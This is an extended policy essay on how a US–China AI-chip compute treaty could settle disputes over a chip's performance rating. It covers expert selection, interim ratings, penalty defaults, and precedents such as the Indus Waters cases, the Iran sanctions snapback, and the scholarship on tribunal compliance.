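I expect less bias in a speed test than in a legal judgment, because the other side can repeat the test. But experts on Chip X would also have to judge whether an "ordinary" technician could remove the cap, which nobody can measure. If chip experts shared the judges' biases, a panel of Germans, Japanese and Dutch would lean toward the United States on such questions, even with no American members.

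### Choosing experts for Chip X

The simplest method is to exclude American and Chinese citizens, as WTO panels do in disputes between the two countries unless both governments agree otherwise. That would leave enough people to measure Chip X, but few who could calculate its peak performance. Nationality is also a poor guide to independence. The rule would admit an Indian citizen who had worked at Nvidia for ten years and exclude an American professor who had never taken money from a chip company. Beijing might also refuse to treat a Taiwanese TSMC engineer as a third-country expert, because it regards Taiwanese people as Chinese citizens.

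Alternatively, each government could name one expert and the two could share a neutral chair. This would bring in the people who know the chip best. If the named experts behaved like judges at the International Court of Justice, each would support the government that appointed them 85 to 90 percent of the time. If they also voted independently, they would split in about 75 to 82 percent of cases, leaving the chair to decide. On a numerical question, the panel could take the middle of the three figures. If the experts reported 500 and 800 TFLOP/s and the chair 616, the chair's figure would become the result. The method therefore still depends mostly on finding one trustworthy person to serve as chair, though the chair could question two well-informed colleagues.

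The governments could also choose from a list by striking names. The arbitration rules of the UN Commission on International Trade Law provide for a list of at least three names. Each side has 15 days to cross out the people it rejects and rank the others. The rules don't limit the number of strikes, so a government can cross out everyone, in which case the appointing authority chooses freely.

A limit on strikes would prevent that, but it would give more power to whoever writes the list. Suppose the list for Chip X has 15 experts and each government may strike five. If 11 of them come from US allies, the United States can strike the other four, and everyone left will come from an allied country whatever China does. If eight come from allied countries and seven from elsewhere, and each government strikes five from the group it trusts less, three allied experts and two others will remain.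 The treaty should therefore set the balance of the list before any chip is in dispute.

If the two sides can't agree on an expert, an outside authority could appoint one, as the World Bank did when it chose Lafitte for the Baglihar dam. But the bank's president has always been an American citizen, so China would probably want a different authority. In other disputes, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration often fills this role. China might object to that office too, because the court's staff administered the South China Sea arbitration, whose 2016 ruling Beijing rejected.

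A less political candidate for appointing authority is the director of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris. The United States and China both belong to the bureau's treaty organization, and their national measurement institutes already take part in comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object and publish the differences. The bureau has no experience with AI chips or with appointing experts for arms control, but its staff know who is good at careful measurement. Whoever fills the role should have a deadline of days to appoint the experts.

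Any of these methods needs disclosure rules, as the collapse of the hormones ruling showed. Candidates for the Chip X case would have to list employers, research grants, patents and shares, including those of close relatives. Under one widely used set of guidelines, arbitrators should disclose any work for a party within the past three years. A stricter treaty could disqualify anyone who had worked for the maker of Chip X or a direct competitor in that time. Extending the rule to every university that had accepted free Nvidia hardware might leave no eligible candidates. A sensible compromise is to apply the strict rule to the person who decides and let specialists with declared ties serve as advisers.

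Finally, the governments could stop looking for neutral specialists and pair an American specialist with a Chinese one. The two would test Chip X together and publish separate lists of the findings they agree on and those they dispute, with reasons. English courts already ask opposing experts for such a statement. The pair would probably agree on the capped speed and the fastest measured run, but disagree about the peak and how easily an ordinary buyer could remove the cap.

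Talks on detecting nuclear tests offer both an encouraging and a discouraging precedent. Western and Eastern scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed within two months on the design of a worldwide detection system with about 170 land stations and ten ships. New American data then suggested that the system would miss more underground explosions than the scientists had thought. When American and Soviet experts met again in late 1959, they couldn't agree on what the data meant and filed separate statements.

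Paired experts can't set a rating when they disagree, but they can leave the neutral expert much less to do. The neutral would only need to know Chip X well enough to follow two specialists arguing about a short list of points, and many more people could do that than could match the knowledge of the chip's designers. I would combine the two methods by having the pair run the tests and a neutral from a balanced, preapproved list decide whatever they dispute.

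### How neutral countries learned to monitor nuclear tests

In the late 1950s, the nuclear powers had much of the expertise in detecting nuclear explosions, just as American and Chinese companies now have much of the expertise in AI chips. Other countries spent decades building their own expertise in detection.

Much of the early equipment came from the United States. From 1961, the US government installed identical seismometers at about 120 stations in some 60 countries, mostly at universities and observatories, and made the recordings widely available. It wanted better data for detecting Soviet nuclear tests, but the network also gave earthquake researchers around the world good instruments and training. A comparable US program today would give universities in 60 countries the same AI chips and testing tools.

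Sweden built its own seismic station at Hagfors, run by its defense research institute. In 1965 Sweden proposed that countries share their recordings in a "detection club", so that states without nuclear weapons could judge for themselves whether someone had tested one. Norway agreed with the United States in 1968 to host NORSAR, an array of 132 seismometers in 22 clusters, spread over an area about 100 kilometers across. Although the United States paid for most of it and Norway is a member of NATO, NORSAR's scientists gained an international reputation for sound work. An institution may not need neutral funding if outsiders can check its results.

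The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976 on Sweden's initiative. Swedish scientists chaired it throughout, and Frode Ringdal of NORSAR served as its scientific secretary. The group was not strictly neutral, since governments on both sides of the Cold War sent experts. It worked because its members kept to the narrow technical job of designing a system for exchanging and analyzing seismic data, and did not rule on whether a particular event had been a nuclear test.

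The group then tested its design in three increasingly ambitious experiments. In the first, 37 countries exchanged data from 75 stations for two months in 1984. The second, in 1991, used faster communications and experimental data centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The third began in January 1995 with a prototype of the center that now serves the test-ban treaty. When negotiators finished that treaty in 1996, they could include 170 seismic stations because the experts had spent 20 years working out how such a network should operate.

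These scientists did not settle every dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union still needed the Joint Verification Experiment to calibrate their estimates of the size of each other's explosions, because outsiders had no independent measurements from the test sites.

A chip laboratory would need much less equipment. At 2025 H100 prices, 16 units each of ten chip types would cost about $5 million, before staff and electricity. The staff could practice on chips already on the market and publish their results for the makers to criticize. The rock under a test site stays the same, but makers bring out new chip designs every year or two, so the laboratory would have to keep buying them.

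Starting early would matter more than spending heavily. Scher and Thiergart say that governments must begin developing mutually trusted data centers, among other things, well before they need them. A country such as Switzerland or Singapore could open a testing laboratory before any treaty exists and invite American and Chinese engineers to work there. The laboratory would need Washington and Beijing to allow it a regular supply of new chips from both countries and to let it test the chips' firmware as well as their speed.

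## Which rating applies while the dispute is pending

The maker can keep shipping Chip X while the parties argue over its rating. A treaty therefore needs an interim rating, which applies to a disputed chip until the dispute ends. In the earlier examples, the declared rating stood until somebody changed it. Other rules are possible, and this one gives the declaring party a reason to delay. The options and remedies below are inferred for Chip X and checked against older treaties.

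### What delay costs

Suppose the maker ships 25,000 units of Chip X a month. The two governments' ratings differ by 4,800 TPP, or 0.303 H100-equivalents, per chip. After a 12-month dispute, owners will have installed 300,000 chips, and a wrong interim rating will have left about 91,000 H100-equivalents uncounted or wrongly counted. If the dispute is limited to 90 days, those figures fall to 75,000 chips and about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

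| Procedure | Length | Chips installed | Largest miscount (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert, on the timetable suggested earlier | 2.5 months | 62,500 | 19,000 |
| Any procedure with a 90-day limit | 3 months | 75,000 | 23,000 |
| Panel without an appeal | 5 months | 125,000 | 38,000 |
| Any procedure that takes a year | 12 months | 300,000 | 91,000 |
| Panel and appeal at the WTO's average pace | 27 months | 675,000 | 205,000 |

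The miscount grows in proportion to the delay, but the computing that owners can do with it grows faster, because the early chips run for the whole period. If the maker ships *r* chips a month, the ratings differ by *g* per chip and the dispute lasts *T* months, then:

Miscount at the end = *r* × *g* × *T*

Computing done with the miscounted capacity = ½ × *r* × *g* × *T*²

The second result is in H100-months. It is 546,000 for a 12-month dispute, or about 45,500 years of work by one H100, and about 2,800 years for a 90-day dispute. A dispute that lasts four times as long therefore allows 16 times as much miscounted computing. At full speed, this would be enough for about 1,400 training runs of the forbidden size in the 12-month case and about 90 in the 90-day case.

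How much of this matters depends on what the treaty limits. If it set a ceiling on each country's total capacity, all 91,000 would count. The MIRI draft instead limits the size of unmonitored sites, and most chips like Chip X would go to large data centers, which would have to be declared under either rating. But if one chip in a hundred went to unmonitored sites of 31 chips each, there would be about 97 such sites after a year. If the challenger was right about the cap, each site could complete a forbidden run in about 15 months.

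### Six possible rules

The table shows the miscount after 12 months under six rules. It assumes that the maker's previous chip had a rating of 6,400 TPP.

| Interim rule | Rating of Chip X (TPP) | If users can remove the cap | If the cap holds | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared figure | 8,000 | 91,000 too low | Correct | Declaring party |
| Challenger's figure | 12,800 | Correct | 91,000 too high | Challenging party |
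| Higher of the two | 12,800 | Correct | 91,000 too high | Challenging party |
| Previous chip's figure | 6,400 | 121,000 too low | 30,000 too low | Declaring party |
| Midpoint | 10,400 | 45,500 too low | 45,500 too high | Whichever side is wrong |
| Bar on installing the chip | None | 243,000 idle | 152,000 idle | Challenging party |

If the declared rating applies until the ruling, a government has a reason to declare a falsely low one even if it expects to lose, because it benefits in the meantime. A challenger has little reason to invent a complaint, since the rating stays the same while the case is open, though it might file one to examine a rival's chip.

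If the challenger's figure applies instead, the challenger can overstate the chip's performance. It could claim that Chip X reaches 2,000 TFLOP/s, which would make the interim rating 32,000 TPP and cut the number of these chips allowed at an unmonitored site to seven. A government could do this to every new chip from its rival, and the rival would soon do the same.

Using the higher of the two figures gives the same result for Chip X and creates the same temptation. The rules differ only when the challenger says a declared rating is too *high*. A government might overstate its chips' ratings if the treaty based each country's future allowance on its existing stock, or gave credit for scrapping old hardware. The lower figure is then safer, so drafters who want the cautious rule should specify the figure less favorable to the declaring party.

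Using the previous chip's figure is attractive mainly because neither government can change that figure by making a claim. But new chips are usually faster than old ones, so the declaring party gains from delay even if its declaration was honest. It might welcome a challenge, because a dispute would lower Chip X's rating from 8,000 TPP to 6,400. The rule also gives makers a reason to present a new design as the successor to their slowest product, and it doesn't cover a company's first chip.

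Using the midpoint between the two sides' figures halves the worst error but gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. If the declared rating is 500 TFLOP/s and the challenger claims 1,100 instead of 800, the midpoint rises from 650 to 800. If the declaring party expects a claim of 800, it can declare 200 instead of 500 and lower the midpoint from 650 to 500.

Barring installation during the dispute prevents any miscount, because nobody can use the chip. It also removes the reason to declare a low rating. But after a year, 300,000 chips would be sitting in warehouses. Even at the declared rating, they would be worth about $4.7 billion, based on the 2025 price of H100s per unit of capacity. A challenger could also use a complaint it knew to be weak to keep its rival's best product out of use for much of the chip's commercial life.

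No rule is harmless, so the choice depends partly on which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the chance that users can remove the cap, and suppose that undercounting a given amount of capacity does *k* times as much harm as overcounting it. The expected harm is *p* × *k* × 91,000 under the declared figure and (1 − *p*) × 91,000 under the higher one. The higher figure is better whenever:

*p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

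If undercounting is four times as bad as overcounting, a 20 percent chance that the challenger is right is enough to justify using the higher rating during the dispute. There is a good case for treating undercounting as much worse, because an owner who was held back can install more chips later, while nobody can undo a training run. But challengers are less likely to be right if they learn that any complaint will raise the rating, so the higher figure is a sensible interim rating only if false challenges carry a penalty or a challenger has to show some evidence first.

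### A number based on evidence

START also provided an interim rating by counting each missile at its highest tested number of warheads, based on evidence that both governments could observe. For most new types, the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* also set a minimum, equal to 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight (roughly the load it can deliver) divided by the weight of the lightest warhead vehicle tested on such a missile, rounded down. For example, a missile with a throw-weight of 4,100 kilograms and warhead vehicles of 200 kilograms would count as carrying at least eight warheads, even if its owner had tested it with only six.

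If the front section that held the warheads had a fundamentally new design, the joint commission had to agree whether the minimum applied. Until it agreed, the missile counted at the tested number, six in this example. Since the minimum could only raise the count, the owner had no reason to hurry the talks. The treaty limited this problem by allowing each side at most two new types of this kind.

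A chip treaty could adopt both ideas. The interim rating could be the highest speed documented either in a test the other side can repeat or in the maker's own literature. If a challenger had run Chip X at 616 TFLOP/s, the chip's interim rating would be 9,856 TPP. If the true peak was 800 TFLOP/s, the undercount after 90 days would be about 14,000 H100-equivalents instead of 23,000. A challenge based only on suspicion would not change the rating.

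The treaty could also cap the number of disputed chips that get a lenient interim rating. If the declared figure applied to only the first 25,000 chips and the challenger's figure applied to the rest, the undercount could not exceed about 7,600 H100-equivalents, however long the case lasted. This would work best if the challenger had to support its figure with evidence, since otherwise it could inflate the rating for chips above the cap.

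### Penalty defaults

The higher figure also puts pressure on the government better placed to end the argument. This reasoning comes from contract law, where a default rule is the term a court reads into a contract when the parties wrote nothing on the point. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the American scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term the better-informed party would dislike, rather than the term most parties would have wanted, which many scholars favored. The better-informed party then has to reveal what it knows to avoid the disliked term. Ayres and Gertner called such a term a penalty default.

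One of their examples is an English case from 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court held that the carrier did not owe the miller his lost profits, because it could not have foreseen them. Under that rule, a miller who wants protection has to tell the carrier how much is at stake, which he could keep to himself under the opposite rule. Once told, the carrier can take more care or charge a higher price.

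With Chip X, the maker knows far more than the challenger about how the firmware lock works. If the declared figure applies during the dispute, the maker gains by saying nothing. The declaring party has a reason to produce the design documents if the higher figure applies, because it loses capacity every week that the silence continues. The same reasoning supports the earlier suggestion that a secretariat use the highest figure consistent with the evidence until the documents arrive.

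START used a similar rule for cruise missiles launched from bombers. A newly tested long-range type counted as nuclear unless it carried no nuclear warhead and inspectors could distinguish it from the types that did. The owner knew what the missile carried and could build it so that others could tell. A chip treaty could likewise count a capped chip at its full speed unless inspectors can distinguish it from an uncapped one.

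The United States has also tried this approach on chip makers. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security told contract chip factories to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process was a controlled AI chip. One way to rebut the presumption was to have an approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. This test was well chosen because a transistor count is a single number that reveals little about how the chip works.

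The theory is less certain to work on the maker of Chip X, partly because the treaty would penalize a government, while a company has the knowledge. The government would have to pass the penalty on to the company, for instance by restricting its sales until it cooperated, and might be reluctant to do that to a national champion.

The size of the penalty also depends on the treaty. Under a national ceiling, overcounting Chip X for a year would displace other chips worth about $2.8 billion at 2025 H100 prices, and overcounting it for 90 days would displace about $0.7 billion worth. A maker would probably let inspectors examine the lock to avoid such a loss. It might still refuse to hand over its signing keys or the design of its arithmetic units, which could be worth more than that to a competitor. Under the MIRI draft's site limit, the penalty would have little effect on a maker that sold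 mainly to large declared data centers.

No company can prove that a software lock will never fail. But chip makers can permanently disable parts of a chip by burning out tiny fuses inside it at the factory, which an inspector could confirm much more easily. A penalty default might therefore have its main effect before any dispute, by persuading makers to use physical caps instead of firmware. For that to happen, the interim rating would have to drop as soon as the maker supplied the proof. If the challenger could keep the high figure in place by prolonging the case, the maker would gain nothing from disclosure.

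Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains no penalty defaults, because courts had other reasons for the rules that Ayres and Gertner cited. His objection concerns what judges were doing, so treaty drafters can still adopt the idea deliberately. But contract law offers less evidence that penalty defaults work than the theory's fame suggests.

### The order to stop pouring concrete at Ratle

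If a treaty doesn't say which rule applies while a dispute is pending, the decision falls to whoever hears the case, who may lack the power to make it. In the dispute over India's Ratle dam, Pakistan feared that India would finish the contested parts before Michel Lino, the neutral expert, could rule on them. In February 2025, Pakistan asked Lino to obtain India's promise not to pour concrete for part of the spillway until 30 days after his second site visit. India replied that such a direction would amount to an interim measure, and that the Indus Waters Treaty did not empower a neutral expert to issue one.

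Lino refused the request that April, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. He reasoned that the treaty let him organize the proceedings, but a pause would affect the dam's construction. He noted that India planned to start on the spillway and intakes at the end of 2025 and finish in the second half of 2027, possibly before his decision. He could only warn that India might have to modify finished work, including concrete structures.

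Pakistan took the problem to the parallel court of arbitration in March 2026. India did not attend the three-day hearing, which ended on April 28, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Indus Waters Western Rivers Arbitration* (2026). The court issued its order on August 31. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) reports that Pakistan had to show that the rights it claimed were at least plausible, and that each measure it requested was necessary to protect its interests, to avoid prejudicing the final decision or to keep the dispute from getting worse. The court held that it could protect the expert's proceedings as well as its own.

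The court granted three of Pakistan's five requests, with changes. India may not pour concrete above certain levels for the dam wall or the power intake until 90 days after Lino's decision. The court reasoned that removing reinforced concrete later would be extremely difficult and costly. Until Lino decides, India must also report any change to its construction schedule.

The court refused the other two requests as unnecessary. One was to affirm that India was building at its own risk, and the other was to direct India to return to full compliance while the court considered the treaty's status, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). The second was largely moot because the court ruled the same day that the treaty was still in force.

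India rejected the order within hours. *Hague court upends India's IWT move* (Bhutta, 2026) reports that India's foreign ministry said the ruling "will have no effect on India's actions" on its projects. The court has no engineers at the site and no way to stop the work.

The order is still worth copying because it is narrow. India can keep working below the specified levels and must hold off only on work that would prejudge the result. For Chip X, the equivalent would be to let an unmonitored site run the 19 chips that both governments accept and hold back only the next 12.

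About four months passed between the hearing and the order. In that time, the maker of Chip X would ship about 100,000 chips, enough to put the count off by some 30,000 H100-equivalents before anyone had decided even which rating applied in the interim. If the treaty itself set an interim rating, that rating would apply from the first day, and the expert would not have to settle the argument about powers that Lino faced.

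### Defaults that one side cannot block

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under a rule of this kind. The 2015 nuclear deal had lifted them, and Security Council Resolution 2231 set out how to bring them back. If a participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the Council had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the relief (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Unless that resolution passed, the sanctions came back automatically.

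Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions, but under this wording a veto could only block the continuation of relief. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes the mechanism as one that "cannot be blocked". France, Germany and Britain gave notice on August 28. On September 19 the resolution to continue the relief received four of the nine votes it needed, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. A second attempt failed a week later, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* (2025). The sanctions returned on September 27 without another vote.

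Opponents instead challenged the validity of the notice. Russia argued that it had no legal effect because the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. The British ambassador answered that a participant only had to notify the Council of an issue that it *believed* to be significant non-performance, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports. The text seems to support her, but Russia has not accepted the result. It also maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025, and that the Council is finished with the matter, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

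Monitoring the sanctions still depended on ordinary votes. The sanctions' return also revived a panel of experts to monitor them, but the Council never approved the members the Secretary-General proposed. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 of the 15 Council members supported. Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions remain in effect. A chip treaty could fail in the same way if the interim rating changed automatically but inspectors needed the declaring party's consent to count the chips, so appointments and inspection visits would need defaults too.

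Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours. The council may stop only a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may vote.

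Under the same article, the council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right after the inspectors report, so the accused state can't use a claim of abuse to delay the inspection. If the council finds abuse, it considers whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well either rule would work.

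A test of Chip X could start on similar terms, but in a council with only two members, the authority that appoints the experts would have to screen out frivolous requests. It would only need to check that the challenger had named the chip, stated its own figure and supplied some evidence, which should take a day or two.

### Deadlines, deposits and corrections

A deadline is the most valuable remedy because the harm grows with the square of the delay, but it helps only if missing it has a consequence. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General's emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless both governments keep them, which favors whichever government preferred the old number. In a rating dispute, the consequence should fall on whoever caused the delay. If the declaring party had not delivered chips and firmware within two weeks, the challenger's figure would replace the declared one. If the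 challenger missed its own deadlines, the challenge would lapse. If the expert was late, the interim rating could move to the expert's draft figure, which neither government controls.

Depositing disputed chips in sealed storage can protect both sides while the case is pending. Suppose a country's ceiling leaves room for 25,000 units of Chip X a month at the declared rating, but only 15,625 at the challenger's. The declaring party could install 15,625 a month and store the other 9,375, or about 28,000 chips over 90 days. If it won, it could install the stored chips the next day, having lost some time but no hardware. It could also shut down older chips of equal capacity and keep every Chip X running, which would cost it less and give the challenger the same protection.

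The challenger should have something at stake as well. Making the side further from the final figure pay the laboratory's fee, as in umpire assay, would hardly deter a government when the chips are worth billions. Losing computing capacity would be a better deterrent. If the interim rating followed the challenger's figure, each extra 100 TFLOP/s in its claim would inflate the count by about 7,600 H100-equivalents over 90 days. A challenger that exaggerated would have to lose at least that much of its own allowance for a similar period to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

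The charge could also rise with the distance between each government's claim and the final figure. If the expert settled on 670 TFLOP/s, the declaring party would be 170 away and the challenger 130. Under a proportional charge, a government that wants to pay as little as possible would do best to claim the middle of the range it expects. A rule that charges only the side further away would shift the charge from one party to the other at 650 TFLOP/s, the midpoint between their claims, so they would fight hard over small differences near that point. Neither charge would be fair in the first dispute over what the formula means, because a government that reads an ambiguous rule honestly has not misreported anything.

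When the dispute ends, the parties have to correct the count. The final rating should apply to every Chip X already installed. If it applied only to new chips, a maker could ship as many as possible before the ruling and keep the benefit permanently. Owners of sites that are now too large would need a short period, perhaps 30 days, to declare them or remove chips. Owners in other countries, who may have relied on the declared rating in good faith, would have a fair claim to compensation from the maker.

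Correcting the chip count after a dispute does not undo the computing that uncounted chips did in the meantime. A declaring party whose uncounted chips had grown to 91,000 H100-equivalents by the end of a year could offset that computing by shutting down the same capacity for six months, since both come to about 45,500 H100-years. This would deter low declarations, because delay would bring no lasting gain in computing, but it would not erase a model already trained. Compensating a country whose chips were rated too high in the interim is harder. Letting it exceed its ceiling for six months would create the danger that the ceiling exists to prevent, so money is a safer remedy.

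The parties could avoid much of this by starting earlier, since makers have working samples of a new chip for some time before they ship it in volume. If the treaty required a declaration and sealed samples 90 days before the first commercial delivery, a dispute that began at once and kept to a 90-day limit would end before anyone installed a Chip X. But competitors would learn about the chip a little sooner, and a challenger that discovered the removable cap only after the launch would still need an interim rating.

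## Whether states comply more with independent bodies or with bodies they control

The government that loses the dispute over Chip X has to apply the final rating to its own data centers, and no police force can make it do so. India has rejected the orders of the court of arbitration set up under the Indus Waters Treaty, while the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle its Krasnoyarsk radar without any ruling against it. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether governments are more likely to obey judges they control or independent ones.

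### Two theories of why losers comply

In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, Posner and Yoo (2005) call a tribunal dependent if the disputing states appoint its members for a single dispute. Members of an independent tribunal serve fixed terms, and states can't refuse its jurisdiction case by case. Posner and Yoo think dependent tribunals work better.

In their account, two states keep a treaty because each expects the other to retaliate if it cheats. But when the facts or the text are unclear, each may believe it is complying. Both can then learn from a neutral decision what compliance requires. The losing state accepts the decision if doing so hurts it less than losing the benefits of future cooperation would. Arbitrators who want more work have a reason to choose outcomes both states can tolerate, while a permanent judge is freer to follow moral ideals or the interests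 of other countries.

Posner and Yoo's main illustration resembles a dispute over a chip's speed. The border between the United States and Mexico followed the Rio Grande. By treaty, it moved with the river if the banks eroded gradually but stayed where it was if the river suddenly changed course. After a flood in 1864, both countries claimed the land between the old and new channels, known as the Chamizal Tract. Posner and Yoo reason that if each government's scientists favored its own side, a tribunal that heard both could reach a better answer than either. Yet when this dependent tribunal divided the tract in 1911, the United States refused the award on the ground that the arbitrators had disobeyed their instructions. The two governments did not settle the matter until 1963.

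Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that independence makes a state's promises credible. If states expect a tribunal to give in to pressure once a dispute begins, they trust the treaty less from the start. An independent tribunal makes it more likely that someone will detect a violation and correctly label it, which makes cheating less attractive. Governments can still restrain the judges by drafting precise rules, controlling appointments or threatening to leave, an arrangement Helfer and Slaughter call "constrained independence".

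Later events at the WTO give each side some support. Helfer and Slaughter cited its Appellate Body as an independent court that political pressure kept within bounds. *Competition and Control*, a 2008 commentary in Opinio Juris, disputed Helfer's view that the existing controls on international courts were sufficient. The United States later went much further than such pressure by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, as Posner and Yoo's theory would predict. But the interim appeal arrangement that China joined suggests that many governments still value binding rulings.

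The two pairs of scholars disagree less about disputes between two countries. Helfer and Slaughter concede that dependent tribunals may work as well as independent ones there, because each state can retaliate directly against the other. Their case for independence is strongest when other countries depend on the result. In their example, two states argue over a migratory fish stock, and a tribunal eager to please both might let them overfish at everyone else's expense. If Washington and Beijing traded lenient chip ratings, they would harm a compute treaty's other members in the same way.

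### The compliance figures

Posner and Yoo give a tribunal one point for each of five features: compulsory jurisdiction, no right for a state to have a judge of its own nationality, permanence, fixed terms for judges, and a right for other states to intervene. Arbitration for a single dispute scores zero, and the WTO's Appellate Body scores five.

Some of Posner and Yoo's best evidence comes from the International Court of Justice, because the same court hears cases on three bases. Two states may agree to submit an existing dispute, a treaty may send disputes to the court, or both states may have accepted its compulsory jurisdiction in advance. Using data collected by the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, they report that compliance falls as the states' control over the case weakens. The last column of the table below shows how far the compliance rates could move if the rulings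 without a recorded outcome were all failures or all successes.

| Basis of jurisdiction | Complied, of rulings with a known outcome | Rate | No outcome recorded | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | 12 of 14 | 86% | 1 | 80–87% |
| Treaty clause | 9 of 15 | 60% | 32 | 19–87% |
| Compulsory | 4 of 10 | 40% | 20 | 13–80% |

In some of the missing cases there was presumably nothing to comply with, so the true ranges may be narrower. But the 40 percent figure is weak evidence, because two thirds of the compulsory cases are missing. Helfer and Slaughter cite a later count by Colter Paulson, which covers 14 cases filed since 1987. He found full compliance in nine and partial compliance in five. He found no link between special agreements and compliance.

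The record of older arbitrations has a similar gap. Posner and Yoo use a survey of 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989, but the outcome is known for only 220 of them. The survey reports compliance in 206 of those 220, or 94 percent. The rate would fall to 44 percent if every case with an unknown outcome were counted as noncompliance.

Trade disputes allow a comparison closer to before-and-after, because in 1995 the WTO's procedure replaced a more dependent one under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which let the loser block a ruling. Losing governments complied fully in 54 percent of 68 GATT cases from 1980 to 1994, and in 73 percent of 41 WTO cases from 1995 to 2000. Posner and Yoo point out that the difference isn't statistically significant. Helfer and Slaughter object to the choice of years, since full compliance over GATT's whole history was only 42 percent. Even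 for the years Posner and Yoo prefer, the overall rates don't favor the dependent system. Their evidence for it comes from disputes between the United States and the European Union, where full or partial compliance fell from ten of 16 cases under GATT to two of six under the WTO, but six cases are too few to be strong evidence.

Posner and Yoo also set aside the two European courts that score high on both independence and compliance, arguing that European states form a political community that can enforce judgments and correct judges' mistakes. Helfer and Slaughter answer that the European Court of Human Rights also covered Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan. For chips, excluding the two courts seems reasonable, since the United States and China share no parliament, executive or system of courts. But without them, Posner and Yoo have only a handful of tribunals left to compare.

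The scale also combines features that treaty drafters could choose separately. Born (2012) complains that nearly all commentary overlooks newer tribunals, such as those for commercial and investment disputes. Many of these use arbitrators appointed for a single case, yet courts in most countries will enforce their awards. A neutral chip expert would be a similar mixture. If either government could start the procedure and the expert could be neither American nor Chinese, the expert would score two. Posner and Yoo rate one of the three tribunals in the middle of their scale effective and the other two ineffective, which is almost no evidence of how well such an expert would work.

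### How the choice of cases distorts the rates

Governments decide which disputes to take to a tribunal, so a better tribunal can have a worse compliance rate. Suppose there are ten disputes over chips, eight easy and two hard. With a strong tribunal, governments can predict the rulings in the easy disputes, so they settle those themselves. The two hard ones go to a ruling, and the loser complies in one. With a weak tribunal, all ten go to a ruling, and the losers comply in the eight easy ones. The compliance rate is 50 percent for the strong tribunal and 80 percent for the weak one, even though nine disputes are resolved with the strong tribunal and only eight with the weak one.

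Posner and Yoo themselves concede that this problem may make it impossible to show that independence causes success or failure. That would leave only their weaker thesis, that nobody has shown independent tribunals to be more effective. The problem also affects their figures for the International Court of Justice, because two governments that jointly submit a dispute have usually decided that they can accept losing.

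Helfer and Slaughter also argue that there is selection bias in which tribunals Posner and Yoo studied. They list 15 more international courts, all regional, and argue that the sample gives too little weight to bodies where private parties can sue. This is a fair criticism of a general theory of tribunals, but it matters less for chip ratings, where probably only governments would bring cases.

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal shows how comparing compliance with dependent and independent tribunals can mislead if it leaves out other reasons states comply. The two governments created the tribunal in 1981 to settle claims from the Iranian revolution and the hostage crisis. Each appointed three judges, and those six chose three neutral ones. The tribunal resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims, awarding more than $2 billion to American claimants and about $1 billion to Iranian ones. Posner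 and Yoo count it as a success for dependent tribunals. Helfer and Slaughter reply that a foreign bank already held Iranian money set aside to pay the awards, so compliance was almost assured. This may be the most useful case in the debate for a chip treaty, because the two governments were bitter rivals. It suggests that a treaty should secure compliance before a ruling, for example by keeping disputed chips in sealed storage. But the tribunal dealt with money, and neither government's security depended on an award.

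### How often treaties provide for disputes

Most treaties would presumably have binding dispute procedures if these were clearly in states' interests. *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (Koremenos 2007) examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that only about half have any dispute provision. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) reports that fewer than a third of environmental agreements have one, compared with about twice that share of human rights agreements.

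A dispute provision may require only that the governments negotiate. Between 1960 and 2008, governments signed 186 bilateral treaties on maritime boundaries. Like a chip treaty, these turn technical measurements into a binding limit. Only 76 mention dispute settlement, and 56 of those name negotiation as the preferred method.

Koremenos explains such differences by the problem a treaty has to solve. States are more likely to include a dispute procedure when they are uncertain about important facts or when each would gain by cheating. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) describes how one group of coders classified these problems and another answered more than 500 questions about each agreement's design, so that knowing the design could not influence the classification. A compute treaty would have both problems, so its drafters would probably want some dispute procedure,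 but this (the presence of both problems) isn't evidence for choosing a commission over a court, or the reverse.

Governments also have a reason to avoid binding dispute settlement. Guzman argues in *The Cost of Credibility* that it makes compliance more likely but leaves the parties jointly worse off when a violation occurs anyway. For example, losing a case may damage a state's reputation without an equal gain for the winner. A treaty without a binding procedure is therefore not necessarily meaningless. Koremenos (2014) notes that pressure to comply can come from outside the agreement.

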